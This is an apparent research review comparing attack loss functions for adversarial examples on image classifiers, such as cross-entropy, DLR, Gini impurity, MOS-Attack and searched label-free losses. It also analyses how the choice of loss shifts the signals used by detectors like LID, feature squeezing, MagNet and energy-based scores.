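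Variant A's success could also be partly due to the way APGD returns to its best point each time it halves the step size. On a correctly classified image, cross-entropy is positive and DLR is zero or negative. If the hybrid keeps the initial cross-entropy value as its best loss so far, no correctly classified point can exceed it under DLR, so each halving returns the search to its starting point. Al-Najjar and Jelasity do not say whether they reset this value. If they did not, some of the gain might come from these accidental restarts.

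Antoniou and colleagues also tested whether the losses need to be used in the same run. The table shows robust accuracy relative to the better of cross-entropy and the margin loss on each network, averaged over their 15 CIFAR-10 networks. All attacks used the same total number of steps.

| Way of combining cross-entropy and the margin loss | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two separate runs of 50 steps, counting an error from either | −0.77 |
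| One run, switching after 50 steps | −1.05 |

About three quarters of the benefit therefore comes from trying two different losses, and the rest comes from starting the second search where the first one stopped. On every network, maximising a weighted sum of the two losses was weaker than switching from one to the other.

Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss also helped on all ten of their CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks, by an average of 0.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 on ImageNet. Switching between the margin loss and DLR changed almost nothing, as expected, since the two differ only in their denominator. Plain PGD is a weaker optimiser than APGD, but when it used all three losses in turn, it gave a lower robust accuracy on all 15 CIFAR-10 networks than untargeted APGD with either cross-entropy or DLR.

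### Do more classes widen the gap?

In Al-Najjar and Jelasity's results, DLR beats cross-entropy by about 2 points on the data sets with ten classes, by more than 4 on CIFAR-100 and by 4.9 on TinyImageNet. They do not explain why the gap grows with the number of classes. Misalignment is the obvious candidate, because with more classes, a wider range of cross-entropy values could belong to either an error or a correct prediction.

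Part of the increase occurs because the attacks can fool more images on some datasets, which leaves more errors for a weak loss to miss. Targeted DLR reduces accuracy by 25 points on the smaller CIFAR-10 network, from 92.44% to 67.29%, and by 34 points on TinyImageNet. But the gap between cross-entropy and DLR also grows as a share of these errors, from 8% on CIFAR-10 to 13% on the smaller CIFAR-100 network and 14% on TinyImageNet.

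The older networks that Antoniou and colleagues tested do not show a steady increase. The table gives robust accuracy under cross-entropy minus robust accuracy under DLR, so a positive number means DLR was stronger.

| Data set | Classes | Networks | Average gap | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 15 | 1.1 | −1.7 to 6.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 6 | 2.2 | 0.3 to 4.7 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4 | −0.5 to 1.9 |

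With 1,000 classes, the average gap is the smallest of the three, and cross-entropy is the stronger loss on two of the four networks. The number of classes alone therefore cannot explain the pattern.

The training method seems to predict the gap better than the number of classes does. Three research groups supplied networks for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The gaps on the two data sets were 2.9 and 2.9 points for the first group, 4.0 and 4.7 for the second, and −0.1 and 0.8 for the third. There are only three pairs, and the networks in a pair can differ in architecture or training data, but the gap varies much more between groups than between data sets within a group. The number of classes may still add to the gap under a particular training method, such as the one used for all six networks in Al-Najjar and Jelasity's main comparison. A fair test would be to train networks with the same method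 on 10, 50 and 100 classes from one data set.

### Eight losses at once

Switching uses one loss at a time. In MOS-Attack, Guo and colleagues maximise eight together by working on a small set of altered copies of each image. For each loss, the attack takes the highest value that any copy in the set reaches, and it then tries to raise the lowest of these eight values:

maximise, over the set of copies, min over losses i of ( max over copies k of loss_i(copy k) )

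One copy can be optimised for some losses and another for the rest. Because the minimum and maximum functions are not differentiable everywhere, the attack replaces both with smooth approximations and then runs APGD on the result.

Guo and colleagues number the losses from 0 to 7. Losses 0 to 3 are cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR and a boosted cross-entropy that adds a reward for a confident wrong class. Xia, Li and Li found losses 4 to 7 through an automated search. The test covered 12 CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255 and 5 ImageNet networks at 4/255, all trained for robustness.

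With five copies, MOS-Attack had a higher success rate than APGD with cross-entropy and five restarts on all 17 networks, by 1.9 to 3.8 points. (I calculated these gains from the paper's success rates because four of its printed gains do not match them.) Going from one to five restarts with cross-entropy added only 0.1 to 0.3 points, so extra restarts did not make up for the choice of loss. Even with a single copy, which has to serve all eight losses, MOS-Attack beat one run of cross-entropy by 1.7 to 3.6 points.

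The simplest alternative, which Guo and colleagues call APGD-All, is to run APGD once with each loss and count an image as fooled if any run succeeds. MOS-Attack with five copies did slightly better than APGD-All on ten networks and slightly worse on seven, so its advantage is that it needs five copies instead of eight separate runs.

The two recent studies share one CIFAR-10 network, so their results on it can be compared directly. The step counts include all copies and restarts, and the targeted DLR figure assumes AutoAttack's usual nine targets.

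| Attack | Gradient steps per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 50 | 70.28% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 70.28% |
| APGD, DLR | 100 | 68.23% |
| MOS-Attack, one copy | 50 | 67.75% |
| Eight losses, one run each | 400 | 67.56% |
| MOS-Attack, five copies | 250 | 67.51% |
| Variant A+ | 100 | 67.44% |
| Eight losses, five runs each | 2,000 | 67.33% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | up to 900 | 67.29% |

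Doubling the number of steps did not improve the cross-entropy attack, so too few steps cannot explain why it is the weakest here. The other attacks are within one point of one another. Forty runs with eight losses found about as many errors as targeted DLR alone, which suggests that gradient attacks have few errors left to find on this network.

How an attack combines losses also matters. Guo and colleagues built one version of MOS-Attack from cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR, and another from losses 5, 6 and 7. With three copies, the second version's success rate was 1.8 to 2.6 points higher on all four networks. On three of the four, the first version was no better than cross-entropy with five restarts. Antoniou and colleagues had got better results by using the same three losses in sequence, so standard losses can improve an attack when used in sequence even if combining them in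 this kind of joint objective does not.

### Searched losses that reward doubt

Losses 4 and 5 do not contain the true label. With p for the probabilities and h for the logits, they are

loss 4 = Σ exp(10 · p_k / highest p)

loss 5 = exp( −highest entry of softmax(h + 2 · softmax(5h)) )

Loss 4 grows as the other probabilities approach the highest one. Loss 5 first increases the lead of the top class and then rewards a low probability for that class. Both are largest when all classes have equal probability, so they belong with Gini impurity and entropy. The table shows their values for the running example, where the first class is the true one.

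| Logits | Result | Loss 4 | Loss 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2, 1) | correct | 22,029 | 0.371 |
| (2, 5, 1) | confident error | 22,029 | 0.371 |
| (2.9, 3.0, 2.8) | unconfident error | about 34,100 | 0.612 |

Losses 4 and 5 do not distinguish the clean image from a confident error, and both score a near-tie better than either. Guo and colleagues also found that these two losses formed their own cluster. They took the copies that MOS-Attack produced, reduced each set to the few that mattered most, and recorded which losses each copy served well. A copy served a loss if it reached more than 75% of the best rescaled value in its set. All eight losses were served by 61.3% of the selected copies on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on ImageNet. Among the rest, the two most common patterns were losses 4 and 5 together and the other six together.

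Guo and colleagues infer that there is little conflict between the losses. The percentages probably overstate the agreement, because the attack favours copies that do well on many losses and the selection step favours small sets. There might be less overlap if each run maximised a single loss. The separate cluster is more informative, because it appeared despite this bias towards agreement and matches the formulas.

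The results also list the most successful single loss on each network. A label-free loss was best on 8 of the 17 networks (loss 5 on seven and loss 4 on one), loss 6 on another eight, and loss 7 on one. The success rate printed beside each loss number appears to belong to APGD-All, the combination of all eight runs, and Guo and colleagues do not give a separate rate for the best loss. For an ImageNet ResNet-18, they list loss 5 as best, beside a rate of 74.38%. Cross-entropy, one of the eight losses, reached 70.60%, so loss 5 reached between 70.60% and 74.38%, and its lead over cross-entropy could be anywhere from close to zero to almost four points.

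Loss 6 uses the label, and its success is easier to explain. Its formula is

loss 6 = softmax(−softmax(2 · exp(h) · h)) · (softmax(2h) + 2 · label)

where the label is 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, and the second product adds up over the classes. The exponential makes the inner softmax give nearly all its weight to the predicted class, unless the top logits are small or almost tied. The outer softmax then gives the predicted class a lower weight than the others. When the prediction changes from right to wrong, the true class gains weight and the loss jumps. With ten classes, it is about 0.12 for a confident correct prediction and at most 0.18 for an unsure one, but at least 0.25 for any error. Loss 6 therefore imitates the zero-one loss while keeping some slope, and it avoids the misalignment of cross-entropy. Among errors, it prefers unconfident ones.

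### Where cross-entropy wins

The counts Granese and colleagues published with *MEAD* in 2022 seem to contradict the success of the label-free losses. They attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 that had no adversarial training. The table gives the share of images on which PGD fooled the model under L1 budgets of increasing size.

| L1 budget | Cross-entropy | Gini | KL | Fisher–Rao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
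| 5 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

Cross-entropy had the highest success rate at every budget. On a small MNIST network, it also came first at the largest L1 budget, fooling the network on 85% of the images, but the order of the other losses changed. Fisher–Rao succeeded on 70%, KL on 58% and Gini on 54%.

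The training loss does not explain this result well, although Granese and colleagues call the result unsurprising because cross-entropy was also used for training. KL is nearly the same function as cross-entropy when the clean prediction is confident, as it usually is on an ordinary network, yet KL failed on about a third of the images where cross-entropy could fool the network. Cross-entropy is also often the weaker attack on adversarially trained networks, even though adversarial training commonly minimises it.

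The table instead suggests that the search failed. At an L1 budget of 20, the cross-entropy attack found errors for at least 95% of the images, so the other attacks missed errors that existed within the budget. Doubling the budget to 40 barely helped the two divergences. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of KL was between 64% and 69% of the cross-entropy rate at every L1 and L2 budget, and that of Fisher–Rao was between 51% and 57%.

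A nearly constant ratio supports the explanation based on bad starts, because we would expect one if a fixed share of random starts sent the search towards a more confident correct prediction. However, the counts do not show which images failed. KL had a similar ratio on MNIST at all but the smallest budgets, where few attacks succeeded. The ratio for Fisher–Rao rose from about 52% to 82% as the L1 budget grew from 15 to 40, so bad starts cannot be the whole explanation there.

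With KL loss and an L∞ budget of 0.03125, FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD together succeeded an average of 1.86 times per image, out of a possible 3. PGD can account for at most one success per image, so the other two methods together averaged at least 0.86. The prediction that these two fail with KL because its gradient is zero at the clean image therefore does not always hold. Either rounding errors gave them a useful starting direction, or their implementation did not start exactly at the clean image.

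### Why label-free losses may suit robust networks

Gini does worse than cross-entropy on an ordinary network, while losses 4 and 5 are among the best on robust ones. The contrast is partly because cross-entropy already fooled the ordinary network on 95% of the images, so no other loss could do much better. That does not explain why Gini did so much worse.

Low confidence is a plausible explanation, because adversarial training tends to produce less certain predictions. Suppose a robust network gives an image logits of (1.5, 1.0, 0.5), where the first class is correct. Cross-entropy pushes the second class up 1.6 times as hard as the third. Loss 4 pushes it up about 18 times as hard, so before the boundary it behaves almost like a margin loss. At the confident logits (5, 2, 1), the two losses differ little, with ratios of 2.7 for cross-entropy and 3.7 for loss 4.

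Guo and colleagues' results loosely fit this explanation. A label-free loss was best on four of the five ImageNet networks, where 1,000 classes can share the probability, but on only four of the twelve CIFAR-10 networks. However, neither they nor Granese and colleagues compared confidence with the success of each loss.

Distance to the boundary is another possible explanation, but the CIFAR-10 counts suggest it isn't the main one. With a budget of 8/255, an attack on an ordinary network goes far beyond the boundary, where a label-free loss turns the search back toward it. On a robust network, the same budget may barely reach the boundary, so the search has less room to turn back. If this were the main reason, Gini should come closest to cross-entropy at small budgets. But its success rate rises from 60% of the cross-entropy rate at an L1 budget of 5 to 74% at a budget of 40.

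The way each study counts errors could matter more than either explanation. A label-free attack scores higher if any misclassified image found during the search counts as a success than if only the final image counts. Neither group states which rule it used for these attacks. The two studies also differ in their optimisers and in the label-free losses themselves. One could separate these causes by running Gini impurity, loss 5 and cross-entropy with the same optimiser on an ordinary and a robust network, and scoring every run under both rules.

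## Which statistics do detectors use, and which of them does the loss change?

A detector receives an image and whatever the classifier computes from it, but not the loss used in the attack. The loss can therefore affect detection only by changing the classifier's output for the image or the size and texture of the perturbation. Some detectors measure mainly the output, some mainly the perturbation, and some both.

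### How five detectors compute their scores

In *MEAD*, Granese and colleagues tested three supervised detectors (NSS, LID and KD-BU) and two unsupervised ones (FS and MagNet).

NSS stands for natural scene statistics, which come from research on image quality. The method rescales every pixel by its surroundings:

rescaled pixel = (pixel − local mean) / (local standard deviation + a small constant)

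In undistorted photographs, the rescaled values follow a regular bell-shaped distribution, and the products of neighbouring values also follow a regular distribution. Added noise changes the width and shape of both. A brightness change of 8 affects these statistics more in a clear sky, where the local standard deviation might be 2, than in grass, where it might be 30. The method fits a curve to each distribution, without using the network under attack, and gives the fitted parameters to a classifier trained on clean and attacked images.

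MagNet's main score also comes from the pixels. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild clean images, rebuilds the input, and the detector measures the average difference between the two versions:

reconstruction error = average over pixels of |x − rebuilt x|^p, with p = 1 or 2

MagNet's autoencoder learned only from clean images, so it tends to reconstruct them well and leave out unfamiliar noise. MagNet's other detectors compare the classifier's predictions on the original and reconstructed images, so they also depend on the classifier's output.

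LID, or local intrinsic dimensionality, estimates how many dimensions the data seem to fill around a point. If points fill d dimensions evenly, the number within a distance r grows like r^d. The detector takes the activations of one layer, finds the input's k nearest neighbours among a batch of clean images, and computes

LID = −1 / ( average over i of log(r_i / r_k) )

where r_i is the distance to the i-th neighbour. With four neighbours at distances 2, 3, 3.5 and 4, the estimate is 3.6. With distances of 3.6, 3.8, 3.9 and 4, it is 22. A high value therefore means that the neighbours are all about equally far away, as they are when a point lies outside the cluster they belong to. The detector repeats this for every layer and trains a classifier on the results.

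KD-BU combines two scores from the end of the network. The first is kernel density, which Pang and colleagues also used. With φ(x) for the activations in the last hidden layer, it is

density = average of exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖² / σ² ), over training images x_i of the predicted class

and σ sets how quickly the contribution of a distant image fades. The second is model uncertainty. The detector runs the input through the network many times with dropout switched on, so that a random selection of units is missing each time, and measures how much the predicted probabilities vary. If two runs give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the network's answer depends on a few units, which is typical of an input near a boundary.

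FS, or feature squeezing, simplifies the image, for example by reducing the number of brightness levels or by smoothing it, and compares the two predictions:

score = Σ |p_k(x) − p_k(squeezed x)|

When the detector squeezes an input in several ways, it keeps the largest score. The score ranges from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 2, when they have no class in common.

### Four statistics of the output

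A detector can also use the classifier's output directly. Three common statistics are the highest probability, the entropy, and the lead of the highest logit over the second. (The margin in an attack loss compares a wrong class with the true one, but a detector does not know the true class.) The fourth is the energy,

energy = −log( exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K) )

which comes from reading a classifier as a model of the images themselves. On that reading, the classifier treats inputs with lower energy as more probable.

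| Logits | Result | Highest probability | Entropy | Lead | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2, 1) | correct | 0.936 | 0.274 | 3 | −5.07 |
| (2, 5, 1) | confident error | 0.936 | 0.274 | 3 | −5.07 |
| (−2, 9, 1) | very confident error | 0.9996 | 0.003 | 8 | −9.00 |
| (2.9, 3.0, 2.8) | unconfident error | 0.367 | 1.095 | 0.1 | −4.00 |
| (7.9, 8.0, 7.8) | unconfident error | 0.367 | 1.095 | 0.1 | −9.00 |

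The first two rows agree in every column because none of these statistics depends on which class has the highest logit. An attacker who matches the confidence of a clean image therefore evades all four. The last two rows differ only in energy. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 5, so energy is the only one of the four statistics that depends on the overall level of the logits.

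For K classes, minus the energy lies between the highest logit and the highest logit plus log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes. A large change in energy therefore mostly reflects a change in the highest logit. Energy still differs between a top logit of 10 and one of 40 when the highest probability is close to 1 in both cases.

Some detectors use the logits without reducing them to one number. Chyou and colleagues set separate thresholds for the highest and lowest logits, because an attack on their specially trained network can make the true class's logit the lowest. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023) combines detectors that take the full vector of logits as input.

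### What each loss should do to the energy

The effect of a loss on the first three output statistics follows from where the attack ends. Impurity attacks stop near a tie between classes, while attacks that end in a confident error produce a high top probability, low entropy and a large lead. The effect on energy takes a short derivation.

Suppose an attacker could move the logits freely. A small step along the cross-entropy gradient then changes the energy in proportion to

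p_y − S

where S is again the sum of the squared probabilities. S never exceeds the highest probability, so the energy cannot fall while the true class leads. Once a wrong class dominates, p_y is close to 0 and S is close to 1, and the energy falls. On the path from (5, 2, 1) through (3.5, 3.5, 1) to (1, 6, 1), for example, it goes from −5.07 up to −4.23 and then down to −6.01. The attack first has to bring down the highest logit, and afterwards it builds up a new one.

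With Carlini and Wagner's objective, the energy changes in the same way until the target logit exceeds the largest other logit by κ. If κ is small, the attack stops while the energy is still close to its peak. If κ is well above the top logit's usual lead on clean images, the energy should end below its clean level, although the attack can also gain part of the lead by lowering the other logits, which does not lower the energy.

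For Gini impurity, a small step changes the energy in proportion to

(p_1³ + … + p_K³) − S²

This is the variance of p_k when the class k is drawn from the prediction, so it is never negative. The energy rises on both sides of the boundary and stops changing only at a tie, or in the limit where one class has all the probability. The same is true of entropy as an attack loss.

Once an attack has succeeded, DLR and cross-entropy can move the energy in opposite directions. For logits of (−3, 5, 2, 1), with the true class first, the gradient of DLR is (−0.25, −0.25, 0, 0.5). The attack therefore lowers the logits of the true class and the winning wrong class equally, and raises the logit of the third-ranked class. A small step in this direction raises the energy, whereas a small cross-entropy step lowers it. An uncapped margin loss would also lower the energy, because it keeps raising the winning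 logit.

These results are exact only if the logits move independently. A change to the pixels moves all the logits at once, and may add a common amount to every one of them. Such a shift changes the energy but not the probabilities or any loss computed from them, so the predictions for energy are less certain than those for the highest probability.

### Predicted signatures

The next table extends the argument to the other detectors. **Every entry is a prediction, not a measurement.** The table compares successful attacks with clean images on an ordinary network, where clean predictions are confident and the perturbation budget is large enough to move an image well past the decision boundary. "High confidence" means Carlini and Wagner's attack with a large κ.

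| Statistic | Depends mainly on | Cross-entropy | High confidence | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | output | close to 1 | close to 1 | low |
| Entropy | output | close to 0 | close to 0 | high |
| Lead of the top logit | output | large | at least κ if targeted | close to 0 |
| Energy | output | lower | lower once κ exceeds clean leads | higher |
| Kernel density | output | low if the attack overshoots | near normal at moderate κ | low |
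| Model uncertainty | output | low | low | high |
| LID | both | high if the attack overshoots | near normal in late layers at moderate κ | high in late layers |
| Feature squeezing | both | near 2 if squeezing undoes the attack, near 0 if not | the same, but squeezing undoes fewer attacks | about 1 or more if squeezing undoes the attack |
| Reconstruction error | perturbation | set by the budget | grows with κ | set by the budget, or smaller |
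| NSS | perturbation | set by the budget | moves further from normal as κ grows | set by the budget, or closer to normal |

The entries on overshooting are based on the structure of the network. In most classifiers, the logits are a linear function of the activations in the last hidden layer, so a top logit far above the usual range requires unusual activations. These lie far from the activations of the training images, even if the classifier is certain of the class. Kernel density should therefore rise as an attack moves from the decision boundary into the wrong class, then fall as it moves beyond that class's training activations. The predicted rise agrees with the results of Pang and colleagues, whose kernel-density detector did worse when κ rose from 0 to 10. They did not use a κ large enough to test the predicted fall.

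When the clean prediction gives the true class nearly all the probability and squeezing restores that prediction, the feature-squeezing score is 2 · (1 − p_y), where p_y is the true class's probability on the attacked image. A confident error of (0.02, 0.96, 0.02) scores 1.96, while a near-tie of (0.49, 0.51, 0.00) scores 1.02. Impurity attacks, which produce near-ties, therefore have a lower maximum score. If squeezing fails to remove the perturbation, a confident error scores almost zero, but a near-tie can still change noticeably because small changes in its logits greatly change the probabilities.

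Reconstruction error and NSS depend on the loss only through the perturbation. Under an L∞ budget, PGD moves each pixel by a fixed step whatever the loss, so perturbations should be similar in size. Impurity attacks could be an exception, because if the search turns back at the boundary, some later steps cancel earlier ones and the final change may be smaller than the budget allows. In attacks that search for the smallest successful change, the loss does affect the size, because a higher κ requires a larger perturbation.

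### Energy measurements on ordinary networks

Two studies of energy test these predictions most directly. In *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024) attacked a WideResNet-28-10 without adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They credit Beadini and Masi (2023) with finding that untargeted PGD produces images with lower energy than natural ones. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2025) followed up in *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models*, repeating the comparison on non-robust CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models and adding FGSM. Both studies used an L∞ budget of 8/255, except that the 2024 study ran Carlini and Wagner's attack under an L2 constraint.

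| Attack | Loss | Energy compared with clean images |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | cross-entropy | much lower, with almost no overlap on CIFAR-10 |
| APGD | cross-entropy | lower, with a little overlap |
| PGD | KL divergence | lower |
| FGSM | cross-entropy | higher |
| APGD | DLR | almost unchanged or slightly higher |
| Carlini and Wagner | margin between logits | almost unchanged |
| Targeted APGD | targeted DLR in its standard form | higher |

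Both studies plot these results as distributions without reporting an AUROC or an average for each attack, so the direction of each shift is clear, but not how much it would help a detector. The effect is large for PGD, at least. Over 50 steps of cross-entropy PGD on three ResNets, the average energy fell by tens of units, though less on deeper networks. Since the energy is tied to the highest logit, the attack must have raised a wrong class's logit far above the logits of ordinary images.

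The 2025 paper describes this fall as a decrease in overall confidence, which conflicts with its definition of energy, where lower energy means a larger sum of exponentiated logits. When the energy falls by tens of units in a ten-class problem, the top logit must rise by nearly as much.

FGSM and PGD use the same loss here but shift the energy in opposite directions. Mirza and colleagues suggest that a single step approximates the maximum of the loss too coarsely. The derivation gives a more specific reason. FGSM computes its only gradient at the clean image, where the true class has the highest score and a cross-entropy step raises the energy. PGD continues after crossing the decision boundary, where a step on the same loss lowers the energy. An energy-based detector therefore responds to both an attack's loss and how far the attack has gone.

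Chyou and colleagues list detection rates for feature squeezing on CIFAR-10 that show a similar pattern. Squeezing detected 29.3% of FGSM attacks at a budget of 8/255 and 35.3% at 16/255, whereas its detection rate for PGD fell almost to zero at the larger budget. This fits the prediction that squeezing fails against adversarial examples deep inside a wrong class. But FGSM also moves every pixel by the full budget, so the texture of its perturbation could account for part of the difference.

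The small shift under DLR also agrees with the derivation. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, the early stop is probably more important than the margin loss. In the 2024 study, the attack with a random target worked more by lowering the competing logit than by raising the target's, which would also keep the energy from falling. Neither study reports results for a plain margin loss run to the edge of a fixed budget. Such an attack should lower the energy much as cross-entropy does.

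Mirza and colleagues explain the rise under targeted attacks by splitting the loss into two energies. They write −z_y as the joint energy of the image and its label, so that

cross-entropy = joint energy − energy

Whether an attack maximises or minimises this difference does not determine which way the energy moves, because the two terms share a logit. An untargeted attack maximises the difference, which suggests that it lowers the energy, but on a confident clean image the true class's logit makes up nearly all of both terms, so raising the joint energy raises the energy as well. A targeted attack minimises the difference for its target, which suggests that it raises the energy, but in the logit model a targeted cross-entropy step changes the energy in proportion to S − p_t, where t is the target. That is positive at the start but negative once the target leads. The measurements do not settle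 the matter, because AutoAttack's targeted APGD uses DLR rather than cross-entropy.

An attack can also succeed without any term that lowers the energy. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) describes an attack that only raises the joint energy, which means lowering the true class's logit. This attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 to about 0.1%. In the logit model, each step changes the energy in proportion to p_y, so the energy rises at first and levels off once the true class's probability is near zero.

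An energy threshold can catch some attacks and miss others. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) treats adversarial examples as low-density inputs that an energy-based model should learn to give high energy. On an ordinary classifier, a detector that flags only high energy would miss PGD with cross-entropy, which produces unusually low energy. One that flags only low energy would miss FGSM and targeted APGD. A detector could use both thresholds, but energy would still provide little evidence of Carlini and Wagner's attack.

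Neither energy study includes Gini impurity or entropy as an attack loss, and neither reports results for a range of κ. The studies therefore do not test the predicted rise under impurity attacks or the predicted fall under high-confidence attacks.

### The two groups under KL divergence

The 2024 measurements are also relevant to why KL attacks fail so often on ordinary networks. On the WideResNet, PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy from 94.78% to 0%. With KL divergence, accuracy fell only to about 35%, and increasing the number of steps to 50 did not lower it further.

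Mirza and colleagues found that the true-class logits split into two groups after the KL attack. The attack had lowered the logit and caused an error in one group, but had raised the logit and helped the classifier in the other. Both outcomes increase the KL divergence. This is good evidence that bad random starts send some KL searches towards a more confident correct answer, which explains why extra steps did not help.

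The energy fell under KL even though more than a third of the attacks failed. A higher logit lowers the energy whether it belongs to the true class or a wrong one. The plots in these studies cover all attacked images, so they mix errors with correct predictions. A detector evaluation that discards failed attacks, as *MEAD* does, would need the energy distribution for the errors alone.

### Robust networks give a weaker signal

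Adversarial training changes these results. An attack on a robust network often fails to reach the boundary or goes only slightly past it. The derivation then predicts that cross-entropy will raise the energy slightly instead of lowering it a lot.

Mirza and colleagues' observations during training fit this prediction. The 2025 study followed networks through fast adversarial training with a one-step attack. Most of the attacked images whose loss rose as intended had higher energy than their originals. In the 2024 study, the energies of clean and attacked images stayed close for most of a standard adversarial training run. They separated when the network began to overfit, and the attacked images then had the higher energy.

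The 2024 study also found that the difference in energy shrank towards zero as robustness increased across eight published CIFAR-10 models, whose robust accuracies ranged from 49.25% to 70.69%. Energy is therefore most useful for detecting attacks on networks that are easy to fool. A threshold chosen on an ordinary network could fail on a robust one, where the same loss may change the energy less and in the opposite direction.

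### Does the loss affect pixel statistics less?

The *MEAD* results provide a rough test of whether NSS and reconstruction error depend mainly on the perturbation rather than on the model's output. If they do, their performance should vary little when the attacker changes the loss but keeps the norm and budgets. The table shows the largest difference in average AUROC, in percentage points, between any two of the four losses (cross-entropy, KL, Gini and Fisher–Rao) on CIFAR-10.

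| Detector | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 0.7 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| MagNet | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| KD-BU | 4.5 | 1.1 | 14.4 |
| LID | 19.8 | 9.3 | 10.7 |
| FS | 19.4 | 13.9 | 19.3 |

The AUROC of MagNet and NSS, the two detectors that work mainly from pixels, varied by less than 4 points across losses under every norm, while that of FS and LID varied by 9 to 20. MagNet's stability under L1 and L2 means little, because its AUROC there was close to 50%, which is chance level, for every loss. Its result under L∞, where its AUROC was about 80%, and the results for NSS are more informative.

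The comparison has two other weaknesses. Attacks with different losses succeeded on different sets of images, and the L2 and L∞ averages include some attacks that did not change with the loss, which reduces the differences between losses. A cleaner test would take the images on which every loss succeeded and add each perturbation to a second image whose prediction it does not change. The perturbation's texture would stay nearly the same while the classifier's output returned to normal, so any detector score that stayed high would have to come from the perturbation.

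## Do detectors trained on one attack loss catch attacks made with another?

Detectors trained on one attack loss often miss attacks made with another, although how much detection drops depends on the detector and on how far the attack pushes the image past the decision boundary. Most of the evidence comes from *MEAD*, in which Granese and colleagues attacked the same images with four losses and tested five detectors on the resulting adversarial examples. Their tables also show that the effect of a change in budget, success rate or number of attacks can easily be mistaken for an effect of the loss.

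### Swapping the loss in two dimensions

The simplest test uses the two overlapping clouds of points described at the start. For each loss, Granese and colleagues trained a detector (a support vector machine with a curved boundary) to separate clean points from attacked ones. The table gives each detector's accuracy.

| Detector trained on | Tested on cross-entropy | Tested on Gini |
|---|---|---|
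| Cross-entropy | 71% | 62% |
| Gini | 63% | 87% |
| Both | 66.3% | 79.8% |

When the test loss changed, the first detector dropped 9 points and the second dropped 24. Training on both losses produced a compromise detector that did worse on each loss than the detector trained on that loss alone.

The budgets were 1.2 for cross-entropy and 5 for Gini, which probably affected the scores. The centres of the clouds are 2 units apart along each axis, so a budget of 5 lets almost every point reach the boundary. The Gini points form a narrow band there, which a detector can learn easily. A cross-entropy attack with the same budget would push most points far beyond the opposite cloud, where there are almost no clean points, and detection would be nearly perfect. So the 87% and 71% scores are not evidence that Gini attacks are easier to detect.

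The fall from 71% to 62% is also hard to explain by where the points lie. Suppose the boundary runs straight between the clouds and each cross-entropy attack uses its whole budget. The attacks then move both clouds until they are roughly centred on the boundary. With equal numbers of clean and attacked points, the best possible detector flags a wide band around the boundary and is right about 67% of the time. The Gini points lie in the middle of that band, so the same detector should score about 80% on them. The small sample may have contributed to the fall. The detector had at most 180 clean points for training and testing, and even with 200 test examples, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 3 points.

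### Four losses and five detectors

For the main experiments, Granese and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network on MNIST, both without adversarial training. They ran PGD at seven L1 and seven L2 budgets, and FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD at six L∞ budgets. They ran each of these attacks once with each of four losses: cross-entropy, KL divergence, Gini impurity and the Fisher–Rao distance.

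They also added five attacks that ran only once at a given setting, because the four losses do not apply to them. DeepFool repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary. HopSkipJump estimates the direction of the boundary using only the classifier's predicted labels. The others were Carlini and Wagner's attack (in an L2 and an L∞ version), Square Attack, and a spatial attack that rotates and shifts the image. In total, they ran 134 attacks on each image.

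Granese and colleagues trained the supervised detectors (NSS, LID and KD-BU) on L∞ PGD examples but do not name the loss used to make them. It was probably cross-entropy, the usual default. Because the loss is unconfirmed, the results on real images cannot strictly show how well a detector trained on one known loss catches attacks made with another.

The table shows the average AUROC, in percent, over the seven L1 budgets on CIFAR-10. The last column uses worst-case scoring, which counts an image as detected only if the detector catches every successful attack on it.

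| Detector | Cross-entropy | KL | Fisher–Rao | Gini | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 67.4 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 67.8 | 62.9 |
| KD-BU | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.8 | 74.3 | 50.9 |
| LID | 69.6 | 69.4 | 69.1 | 88.9 | 50.8 |
| FS | 92.8 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 73.5 | 75.4 |
| MagNet | 49.8 | 49.7 | 49.1 | 50.1 | 49.6 |

Attacks made with losses that are easier for FS to detect are harder for LID. FS outperforms LID by 23 points on cross-entropy attacks but trails it by 15 on Gini attacks, so an evaluator who tested only one of these losses would prefer whichever detector does better on it.

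Granese and colleagues conclude that supervised detectors catch cross-entropy attacks more easily than others. This fits the L∞ results better than the L1 results. Under L∞, all three supervised detectors did worse on Gini attacks than on cross-entropy attacks, but under L1 all three had their highest AUROC on Gini attacks. The L∞ attacks were also the closest to the training examples, so changing the norm could matter as much as changing the loss.

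### Why FS and LID disagree

When squeezing restores the original prediction, a near-tie between two classes scores only about 1, while a confident error scores nearly 2. This is consistent with the weaker FS results on Gini attacks. Granese and colleagues give a similar explanation, that unsupervised detectors mistake inputs near the decision boundary for clean ones.

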